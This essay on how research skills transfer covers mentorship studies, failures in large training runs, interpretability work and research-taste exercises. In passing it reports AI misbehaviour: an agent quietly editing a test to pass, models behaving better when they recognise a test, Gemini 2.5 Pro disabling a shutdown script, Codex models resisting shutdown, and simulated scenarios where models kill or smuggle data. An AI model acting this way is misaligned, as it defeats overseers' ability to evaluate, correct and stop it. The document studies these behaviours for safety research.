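### Students of future prizewinners

People in contact with an experienced scientist may also learn something more general than how to build a device. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) looked for evidence of this in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*. They used the records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017.

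Talented students seek out eminent mentors, so simply comparing their students with other mentors' students would mix the effects of teaching and selection. Ma and colleagues therefore compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with non-winners who had matched them until then on 11 attributes, including citations, publications, number of students and university rank. They excluded prizewinners' students who hadn't graduated before the prize. The idea is that future winners already had the skill that would earn the prize, but students could not yet see it in the mentors' records.

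| Outcome for the protégé | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Joins the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Achieves both and is among the top 25% most cited | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The ratios compare students of future prizewinners with students of the matched mentors, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. Adjusting for factors such as the protégé's own citations and university cuts each raw ratio by more than half. The adjusted ratio is still substantial for prizes, but the ratios for the other two outcomes are only just distinguishable from no effect.

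Protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and coauthored only a small share of their papers with that mentor. If mentors mainly taught facts and techniques for one topic, protégés should have done best by staying with it. Ma and colleagues suggest that protégés learn tacit skills they can use on other topics, such as choosing problems and framing questions. That would be far transfer of research taste, which studies of brain training and chess give little reason to expect.

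However, the study did not measure any of these skills, and success may produce the pattern. A scientist with a long and productive career will probably move into new topics and write many papers without their old supervisor. The finding also holds for protégés in general, so it doesn't show that future prizewinners in particular taught something more portable.

Selection could explain the advantage. Students may have recognised an exceptional scientist from conversation or from reading the papers, even if the citation counts looked ordinary. The early careers don't fit well with the idea that future prizewinners simply attracted stronger students. Both groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and for about ten years the students of non-winners averaged more citations, 37 a year against 28. Future prizewinners may instead have attracted students who already preferred ambitious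 problems that take a long time to produce results.

Mentors can also help without teaching anything. Prizes often depend on nominations, and a mentor who has won one may be well placed to nominate former students. Ma and colleagues found that 74% of the effect on academy membership came through the protégé's own prizes. We would expect this if nominations mattered, but also if the students did better research.

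Learning from a mentor seems to remain useful after people have mastered the basics. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than graduate mentors did. Selection also complicates this result, because promising graduates can choose better postdoctoral positions. But a newcomer who has done several projects alone has probably not missed the best time to find a mentor.

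### What a small project leaves out

A frontier training run spreads one model across thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, and one faulty GPU can stop the whole run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that their job at Meta, on about 32,000 GPUs, had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a job on one server would be interrupted about once every 14 months, and a job on 4,000 servers about nine times a day.

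The worst faults gave no error message. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines that produced numerical errors, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to values above 10 million. Someone who has only debugged small transformers will look for a mistake in the code when the loss behaves strangely, and will usually be right, but on a large cluster they also have to check for faulty hardware.

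Some problems don't appear in small tests. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the 2025 training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. Access to storage became a bottleneck on about 60 machines, although tests on two to four machines had shown nothing wrong. Five organisations had to share their monitoring data to diagnose the problem.

Large runs are also too expensive to repeat. The time training took to restart after a failure varied a lot, so Salpekar and colleagues wanted to measure it several times, but they couldn't afford to at full scale. To check whether their new recovery method harmed the model, they ran experiments on 256 GPUs and extrapolated. A learner who replicates a paper on a small model can do five more runs, but a frontier researcher has to judge which conclusions from a small run will hold in a large one. The storage problem shows how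 that judgment can go wrong.

Frontier teams also use tools that outsiders never see. One tool at Meta collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which GPU the others are waiting for. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. A new employee can presumably learn to use such a tool in a few weeks, so this may be the easiest gap to close. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) warns that many public web-based tools for monitoring training plot only a sample of the measurements, which can hide a sudden spike.

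These accounts all concern training. Safety researchers who only test finished models are more likely to spend their time reading transcripts of what a model did. Suppose an agent works for six hours to make a program pass its tests, and at step 1,140 of 2,000 it changes one of the tests. The researcher has to find that step, check whether the agent disclosed the change, and decide whether it misunderstood the task or cheated. A weak model would probably have lost track of the task much earlier, so its transcripts give little practice at this.

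A weak model may also lack the behaviour that makes an experiment difficult. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour during the test is poor evidence of how it will act elsewhere. Someone who has studied only models that can't recognise tests has had no reason to make a habit of checking for this.

### Whether the gap has shrunk

Better tools have made training much more reliable. The table combines the figures from Salpekar and colleagues with two historical cases from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The third row assumes eight GPUs per server.

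| Meta training run | GPUs | Interruptions a day | Per 1,000 GPUs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (2022, historical) | 992 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 (2024, historical) | 16,384 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recurring job (2026 account) | about 32,000 | 9.2 | 0.3 |
| Estimate for a larger cluster (2026) | 100,000 | 80 | 0.8 |

The rate of interruptions per GPU fell roughly tenfold between the first run and the third, though the definition of an interruption may differ slightly between counts. Clusters grew by a larger factor, so the people running them still face more interruptions a day than in 2022.

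Recovery has also become much quicker. Recovering from a hardware failure took 5 to 10 hours when BLOOM was trained on 384 GPUs, according to *L4* (2025), a paper on automating the diagnosis of such failures. Salpekar and colleagues say a full restart on about 100,000 GPUs takes 10 minutes, and their new method cuts the delay to three. Engineers have turned part of what they knew into software, which is one of the ways Collins thinks tacit knowledge becomes routine.

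This doesn't remove the need for judgment. In Lablup's records, automatic restarts eventually succeeded in only four of 12 cases (33%). Manual recovery succeeded in 12.5%, so automation was a clear improvement if the failures were comparable. At Meta, automation handled many hardware faults well, but people often had to investigate numerical errors. AI agents can take over some of the monitoring, but people will probably be left with the unusual faults.

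Published accounts also help. *LLM360 K2* (2025) documents training an open model on 480 GPUs, with hardware trouble almost every week and four spare machines to replace failed ones. But complete logbooks are still rare, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes. K2 and Solar Open each used about 500 GPUs, while Salpekar and colleagues tested their method on 98,000. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold some of what they know, as the laser builders did.

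A beginner can practise diagnosing some rare failures without a large cluster. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied the effects of silent hardware errors under controlled conditions at a university. They found that these errors could cause brief spikes in the loss or lasting changes to the model's parameters. A teacher could corrupt a few numbers during a student's small training run and ask the student to work out whether the code or the hardware caused the problem. This would teach the student to consider both, but not how to find a faulty machine among 4,000 servers.

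The gap has shrunk most for people who study how models behave. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and use it as an agent. They can also pay to use many frontier models over the internet, but they can't see inside them. A low-stakes project therefore doesn't have to use a weak model. A newcomer could spend a week reading 50 long transcripts from a strong agent, noting every step that looks suspicious, and then review ten of the transcripts with an experienced researcher to find what the newcomer missed.

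## From tiny networks to frontier models: the case of mechanistic interpretability

People who want to learn mechanistic interpretability have often started with very small networks because outsiders can't inspect the internals of frontier models. Some researchers known for work on small networks later turned to safety problems in the most capable models and have written about which of their skills and methods still applied.

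### Adding numbers on a clock

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after ten is three. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network must give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

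The network soon got all the training examples right but did badly on the other pairs, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it fairly suddenly began to get the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had replaced its memorised answers with trigonometry. The network places the numbers at equal steps round a circle and adds them by adding their angles. With only seven numbers, each step would be about 51.4°, which puts 5 at 257° and 4 at 206°. These angles add up to 463°, a full turn plus 103°. That is the angle for 2, the remainder when 5 + 4 is divided by 7.

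The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles, and combines them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the size of a step. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right. In the example, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and all the others score below zero.

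With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network widens this gap by using five circles with different step sizes. On one of them, each step is 14/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 lands right next to the correct one and also scores 0.998. But that answer scores below zero on two of the other circles. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

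An explanation this tidy could easily be wrong, so the researchers tested it in several ways. The five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all 1.4 million combinations of inputs and answers. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 mostly followed a single circle. In the strongest test, removing any one of the five circles made the network's error much larger, while removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%.

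The researchers explained the sudden jump with the same test, deleting the five circles at different points in training to see how much the network relied on them. The network built up the trigonometric method gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its results on new pairs hardly changed. Those results jumped afterwards, as it lost the answers it had memorised.

The paper's list of contributions gives some idea of the skills involved. Tom Lieberum reduced the task to a one-layer network and found surprising wave patterns inside it. Nanda worked out the algorithm from the network's weights and devised most of the tests. Lawrence Chan checked whether the results held for other random seeds, network designs and prime numbers. The work took engineering skill, good experimental habits, and the taste to see that the wave patterns were worth pursuing.

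Nanda already had research experience before this toy project, so his case doesn't show a beginner progressing from a toy project to frontier work. According to the podcast AXRP (2023), he had done several research internships and worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field. The paper thanks Anthropic's interpretability team for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened", so some of the skill used on the toy problem came from a frontier company.

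### Two hundred problems for beginners

Around the same time, Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list graded by difficulty. A beginner could finish the easiest problems in a few days to two weeks after some preparation, while the hardest were ambitious ideas that still needed a plan. One category involved training small networks on simple algorithms and working out what the networks had learned. *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, an online table of these problems, includes modular subtraction and modular addition in a simpler type of network, both modelled on Nanda's project, and other tasks such as sorting a list.

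Nanda thought these problems were less useful than the others, but cleaner and good for practising key skills. He guessed that none of the mathematics of modular addition would carry over to other problems, but that some insights and the underlying mindset would.

The first half of that guess has held up well. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, calls the use of waves elegant but specific to modular addition. Even for modular addition, other researchers soon found that small changes to the training settings could produce a quite different method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* later argued that the different methods are all versions of a more abstract one. A learner who came away believing that networks add by rotating around circles has therefore had to revise that belief twice,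 but could keep the habit of deleting a component to test an explanation.

The list soon became outdated. By July 2024 Nanda no longer recommended it as a source of problems worth working on, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders. He then considered them among the more interesting areas, a view that soon became outdated too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a new list because many of the old ideas no longer reflected what researchers considered the frontier, although it said such lists had been very useful to people entering the field. Someone can still learn to debug a network by working on an outdated problem, but the old list is a poor guide to what matters now.

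### A year on sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A single number rarely stands for a single concept, because networks seem to pack in more concepts than they have numbers by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

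activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern from the dictionary, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Nearly all the f's are zero. For the word "Paris", the few active patterns might mean something like "French city" and "capital". The autoencoder learns patterns that reproduce the activations accurately while using as few as possible at a time, without being given any concepts in advance. People then look at the texts that activate each pattern and try to work out what it means.

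In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team, which Nanda had joined, spent much of 2024 on this work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Google DeepMind, explains that the researchers hoped to make any activation readable, which would have made many other things easier. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the activations for a given number of active patterns, and they found designs that scored better on this measure. But they didn't know how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

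Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, eventually tried autoencoders on a practical task where they expected them to do well, recognising requests with a harmful purpose, including those that used jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals). The usual simple method is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. The researchers thought a probe limited to a few patterns from an autoencoder would pick up fewer accidental features of the training examples and so work better on jailbreaks it had not seen.

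It did worse than the ordinary probe, which was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single pattern couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 patterns could, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders did help find flaws in the data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could achieve similar results on this kind of task. In their blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly getting a promising result for autoencoders, then seeing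 the advantage disappear once they tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison. This discouraged them because they had wanted autoencoders to do better.

Smith and colleagues made research on autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not conclude that autoencoders were useless. The December essay says that the team had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had tested autoencoders on practical tasks from the start. It concludes that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset of examples.

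The researchers were experienced and got quick, accurate feedback, since every new design produced an error figure, but that figure was a poor guide to what they wanted to know. Hogarth's typhoid doctor had a similar problem, though the researchers were much better at discovering it. Their experimental habits seem to have worked even when their choice of measure had not, because they compared a favourite method with a simpler one and published the result when the favourite did worse.

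### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before its release in 2025, the measured rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, according to Google DeepMind's account. But the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested, so the result was hard to trust.

An Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey used steering: they identified a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model worked. The model then showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. The best steering vector came from comparing activations on just one pair of contrasting prompts. Vectors from sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the effort that had gone into them. The autoencoders were still useful for seeing what had changed. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that patterns related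 to evaluations became more active during training.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The subtracted vector may have contained other concepts, including some related to misbehaviour, which Google DeepMind considers unlikely but worth checking. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour rose only in some cases. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* adds that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the effect, because noticing a test could remind the model of its ethical principles. Even with steering, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

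Still, the audit revealed a weakness in the tests that the 0% result had hidden, and the problem persists. Anthropic says that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, with modest effects on its behaviour so far.

The audit is good evidence that people who can manipulate a model's internals can help with an urgent practical problem. It is weaker evidence that starting on toy models helps. Lindsey's team already worked at a frontier company, so their skills only had to transfer between fairly similar tasks, from studying large models to auditing one.

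### What the researchers took with them

The audit is the main example in the December essay, in which Google DeepMind's team explains why it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that seem important for making advanced AI go well and measures progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for goals researchers can't yet measure directly. It writes that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to important problems outside traditional interpretability.

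The team's own history supports parts of that claim much better than others.

| What the researchers had | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Skill at working with activations | They use it for steering and for cheap monitoring with probes |
| The habit of testing rival explanations | They use it on misbehaviour in frontier models, sometimes without looking inside |
| Sparse autoencoders | They keep them for exploration and try simpler methods first |
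| Reconstruction error as a measure of progress | They replaced it with proxy tasks |
| The goal of complete reverse-engineering | They gave it up as their main aim |

A study of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gives an example of the second row. The model was solving maths problems and had been told that it would shut down if it asked for the next one. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, which looked like self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They tested this by stating clearly in the instructions that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

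They used a routine of proposing a harmless explanation, working out what it predicted and changing one thing to check, and didn't need to examine any activations. In Schunn and Anderson's study, professors from other areas of psychology also kept their general experimental habits when working on an unfamiliar topic. The researchers in the shutdown study, though, already knew a great deal about language models. Their explanation also had limits, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.

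The doubtful part of the team's claim is "tastes". Research taste includes choosing methods and deciding what counts as progress, and the team says it went wrong on both. In the essay, the team admits that interpretability researchers, themselves included, have a strong bias towards exciting and fancy techniques. The team seems to have carried over a narrower taste, for investigating strange behaviour until there is a good explanation. This fits Kahneman and Klein's point that professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not others.

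There are also reasons to discount the team's positive claim. The researchers are judging their own past work and would naturally like to think it prepared them for what they do now. Google DeepMind selects its researchers carefully, so they might have done just as well after several years in another empirical field. The essay partly acknowledges this problem, noting that the scientific mindset is hardly unique to interpretability and that safety researchers who like empirical science may have been more likely to enter the field. Nobody has compared interpretability researchers with equally able engineers on the same audit. The team's admissions of error deserve more trust, because it had no obvious reason to invent them.

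The team leaves toy models and tiny language models, such as the smallest GPT-2, out of its default recommended settings because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that won't generalise. The claim about transfer is therefore not a recommendation to spend a long time on them. The team thinks great projects are still possible with these models, but that they need a more convincing link to a real goal. It suggests trying simple methods such as prompting and probes for a few days before anything elaborate, and limiting open-ended exploration to a set period, such as two weeks. A beginner can follow this advice without access to a frontier company.

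### The case for keeping the old ambition

In a comment, Richard Ngo objected to the essay's whole way of choosing problems. He argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the biggest breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what understanding mechanics would do for the world before he understood it himself. Ngo thinks that asking whether a project will be useful within ten years steers people away from curiosity-driven work.

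Ngo also worried that researchers working on proxy tasks could begin by trying to stop models from behaving differently in tests and end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. A newcomer trained on such tasks might then become good at demonstrations and never try to understand anything fundamental. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental approaches, and that much of what Ngo called engineering is what others would call science.

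The team agrees that curiosity-driven research has sometimes been highly fruitful and that part of the field should keep doing it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. The team also warns that people can overfit to a proxy task. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie may score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception.

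Defenders of full reverse-engineering can also point out that few networks have been completely understood. In January 2026 other researchers published a collection of uninterpreted networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. The modular-addition network is better understood despite having about 227,000, so size alone doesn't make a network hard to understand. For people who believe that safety will eventually require full understanding, the failure of one method is a reason to look for a better one, and tiny networks are a sensible place to do that.

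Neither side can show that it is right, because the breakthroughs Ngo hopes for have no deadline, but the disagreement affects what a newcomer should practise. A newcomer who agrees with Ngo needs to learn to work on a question for months without a metric to track progress, which two-week projects won't teach, while one who agrees with the team needs practice at dropping ideas that aren't working. The year spent on autoencoders shows that both would be wrong to assume that falling error means the work is going well.

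### Moving findings between settings

Researchers can test whether findings transfer more directly than whether skills do. Anton de la Fuente did so as a fellow at MATS, a 12-week programme in Berkeley that connects new alignment researchers with mentors. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (July 2026), he and Arthur Conmy, who had also worked on the autoencoder tests, took three lessons about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from one area of research and tried them in another. SFT means training a finished model further on examples of good answers.

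The paper covers alignment training, which tries to make models behave well, and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to behave badly so they can study the behaviour. Its toy models are larger than the modular-addition network: they are language models with about 4 billion parameters that learn a simple habit.

One lesson from model organisms was that a model can lose abilities when it trains on text written by a different model. The researchers first reproduced this in their toy models. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from about 73% to 57–60% when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 had rewritten the training answers, but only to 67–69% when the model being trained had rewritten them itself.

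They then looked at an existing alignment method that fine-tunes Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, on answers written by Claude. The answers express a philosophy of impermanence, which should make the model less self-interested. They measured this in simulated scenarios where the model could kill someone or smuggle out data.

| Fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B | Correct on GPQA | Harmful acts in the scenarios |
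|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's answers mixed with the model's own answers to ordinary requests | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, the model's own answers later | 71% | 41% |

The method worked but considerably damaged the model's abilities. Mixing in the model's own answers from the start, as about 23% of the examples, prevented nearly all the damage and kept most of the benefit. Adding them afterwards repaired the damage but removed the benefit. The last row comes from a separate run, so the exact difference may not be reliable, but it is large.

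That result resembles another finding from model organisms, that later harmless training can erase a behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on two versions of the model that other researchers had released. One version lost 88% of its improvement at its worst point. The other, which had also been trained on documents about the philosophy before training on example answers, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

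The remaining lesson went from alignment training to toy models. Explaining the reason for a behaviour, as well as giving examples of it, can help a model apply the behaviour more widely. The researchers trained a small model on maths answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to maths. It boxed only 10% of its answers to those questions. When the training answers also began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 95%.

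All three lessons held in their new settings, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn general lessons from small experiments. But de la Fuente and Conmy say the results may not be particularly surprising, and the three lessons they chose are not a fair sample of those they could have tested. None of the three originated in a toy model, though toy models were useful for reproducing an effect with few resources and finding its cause. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models. The paper also doesn't measure whether anyone's skills transferred.

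It does contain a good example of a skill worth transferring. To check whether the rise from 10% to 95% came from the model reading a reason, the researchers replaced the reason with a sentence unrelated to boxes: "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, and they don't know why. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, so the reason does seem to matter, but much less than the first comparison suggested. A colleague, Bartosz Cywiński, came up with this check. A beginner working alone could have run it just as easily but might not have thought of it.

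## Exercises for research taste, and whether experts agree

Coming up with a check like Cywiński's is part of what Nanda means by research taste. He believes talent plays a role, but people mostly learn taste and can learn it faster with deliberate practice. Many of the exercises he and others recommend involve asking experienced researchers for their opinions, so the exercises are only as good as those opinions.

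### Four parts of taste

Nanda divides research taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that a result is interesting or an explanation is too simple. The conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the field, such as how a transformer works and what each common method can show. A researcher can use it to explain or overrule a gut feeling. The strategic picture is knowledge of which problems matter and what people have already tried. Conviction is enough belief in an idea to keep going when the first experiments fail.

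Newcomers can learn much of the framework and the strategic picture from papers and conversations, because other people can explain them, but developing intuition takes many examples of decisions and how they turned out. Nanda compares intuition to a neural network that performs badly at first and needs a lot of varied training data.

Nanda finds that people usually feel conviction about their ideas long before they have good reason to, and he often mentors newcomers who are too attached to a flawed idea. Seeing a few exciting ideas fail tends to help. This is a decent argument for low-stakes projects, where overconfidence wastes a week rather than a year.

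### Fast skills first

Intuition is hard to train mainly because data is scarce, especially on choosing projects. Someone who makes one quickly testable decision on each of 200 working days gets 200 lessons a year from those decisions. If each choice of project takes three months to judge, the same person gets only four lessons a year on choosing projects.

Four projects a year are too few to show whether someone is improving. A person whose projects succeed half the time by luck will succeed on at least three of four in about 31% of years. Over 200 decisions, luck would almost never produce a 75% success rate.

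Nanda therefore tells newcomers to learn skills roughly in order of how soon they get feedback.

| Feedback takes | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | Writing and debugging experiments, interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results |
| Weeks | Deciding which experiment deserves priority, knowing when to drop a project, spotting bad ideas without trying them |
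| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

He suggests spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Sprints of one or two weeks follow, with a review at the end of each. The learner should normally then move on unless the project is going very well. Beginners needn't worry about choosing good problems at first, and can extend a published paper or take an idea from a mentor.

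The throwaway phase could include two to 20 projects, so a beginner may finish more projects in a month than a full-time researcher does in a year. But quick results don't always bring quick feedback. Nanda counts interpreting an experiment among the fastest skills to learn, but says that learning to spot the subtle cases where the results don't support the claim takes much longer. His advice is based on his own research and mentoring, with no comparison group that learned the skills in a different order.

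### What each exercise teaches

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah starts from the same shortage of data and suggests collecting lower-quality feedback on far more ideas. The first five exercises in the table are his, and the last two are Nanda's.

| Exercise | Where the feedback comes from | Whether it tracks the truth |
|---|---|---|
| List research ideas and have a mentor score each out of 10 | The mentor | Only as far as the mentor is right |
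| Notice when other people try an idea the learner also had | Their results | Yes, for whether the idea works, though failures often go unpublished |
| Ask researchers how they choose problems | Their explanations | It tracks what they believe about their own choices |
| Read the history of science and ask why some people saw an important direction that others ignored | Later events | Yes, but the reader already knows who was right |
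| List ways in which the learner's own research community has recently been wrong | Recent events and the learner's judgment | Partly, and it may expose mistakes that mentors share |
| Predict a mentor's answer before asking | The mentor | Only as far as the mentor is right |
| Predict a paper's methods and results before reading them | The paper | Yes, for the results, if the paper is sound |

Olah thinks exercises like these helped him and a few people he mentored or managed, but says he is hardly an expert.

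A mentor might score ten ideas in an hour, while trying them all at three months each would take two and a half years. But extra scores from one mentor correct only some errors. With enough examples, the learner will see through occasional harshness caused by a bad mood, but will also pick up any consistent bias, such as overrating fashionable methods.

When learners practice by predicting a mentor's answers, whether they can also check those answers depends on the question. If the mentor suspects that a learner's deception detector is only responding to the length of the answers, the learner can test this the same afternoon and find out whether the mentor was right. But no quick experiment will show whether detecting deception matters more than preventing jailbreaks, so if the mentor says it does, the learner can only find out how well they predicted the mentor's opinion.

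Some researchers advise against relying on mentors. Olah includes a reply from the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who blamed most of his research errors on listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Szegedy added that most of his best work began as ideas everyone called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we rarely hear from people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere. Sergey Gorbunov told junior researchers not to listen to established ones, then pointed out that this advice could also be a reason to ignore him.

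### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

Predicting experts' opinions would be more promising if experts mostly agreed on which ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often they do. Its main aim was to test whether AI models can judge safety research, which required human judgments for comparison.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals for empirical safety projects, three for each of 45 research questions. They then recruited ten reviewers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four reviewers scored each proposal from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time safety researcher. The reviewers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

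Baig and colleagues used a single reviewer's scores to decide which of two proposals counted as better. They included a pair only if that reviewer reported strong confidence about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also allowed each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. The "correct" answer is therefore the proposal that one experienced researcher clearly preferred, since nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out better.

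The next table shows how often reviewers from the other discussion pair had the same preference. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. All rows except the last compare proposals written for the same question.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
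| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |
| The final benchmark, including pairs from different questions | 77% |

The reviewers agreed about as often as if they had been guessing, and discussion alone did not help. Their confidence was not very informative before the discussion, when even weakly confident preferences reached 56%, but it seems to have become informative afterwards. Perhaps people judge their own certainty better after someone has argued with them. But the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 12 percentage points.

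The benchmark's 77% estimate of experienced researchers' accuracy applies only to unusually clear cases. Four reviewers comparing three proposals for each of 45 questions make 540 pairwise comparisons, and only 19 of these met the conditions on confidence and scores. Most of the 92 pairs compare proposals from different questions, which greatly increases the number of possible pairs. Three of the ten reviewers supplied 79 of the 92 answers. Four proposals appear ten times each, and without them human agreement falls to about 70%. Agreement is 83% among pairs where another reviewer scored both proposals, but Baig and colleagues had only 50 such pairs.

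The 19 AI models they tested scored between 41% and 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points each. The best, Claude Fable 5, improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. It chose correctly in 69% of pairs where the proposals answered different questions, not far below the reviewers' 76%, but in only 31% of the 18 pairs where they answered the same question. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

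In the online discussion of *TASTE*, readers objected that the reviewers could talk to each other while the models could not, and that the reviewers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of reviewers' earlier scores, the models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular reviewer liked. A newcomer who practises predicting one mentor's views could easily do the same and mistake the mentor's habits for good judgment.

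### Whether taste can still be a skill

Weak agreement doesn't prove that there is no skill to learn. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability p. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For 53% agreement, p is about 0.62, so reviewers who were right 62% of the time would look almost as if they were guessing. For 68% agreement, p is 0.8. We can't treat these values as estimates of the reviewers' real accuracy, because 53% is also consistent with pure guessing, and reviewers who shared a prejudice would often agree while being wrong.

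The calculation does suggest how to use mentors. If a mentor is right 62% of the time, one opinion is weak evidence, but the majority view of three such mentors would be right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent. The errors of mentors from the same research group probably aren't independent, so it is better to ask people who disagree about what the field needs. It also seems worth asking how sure they are after they have heard the other side.

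Mentors may also agree more in practice than these reviewers did. The proposals had already passed several rounds of filtering, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3, so reviewers were often comparing ideas of similar quality. A beginner's list of 20 ideas will probably include a few that nearly any experienced researcher would reject. Learning to recognise these would save a lot of time even if nobody could reliably rank the rest.

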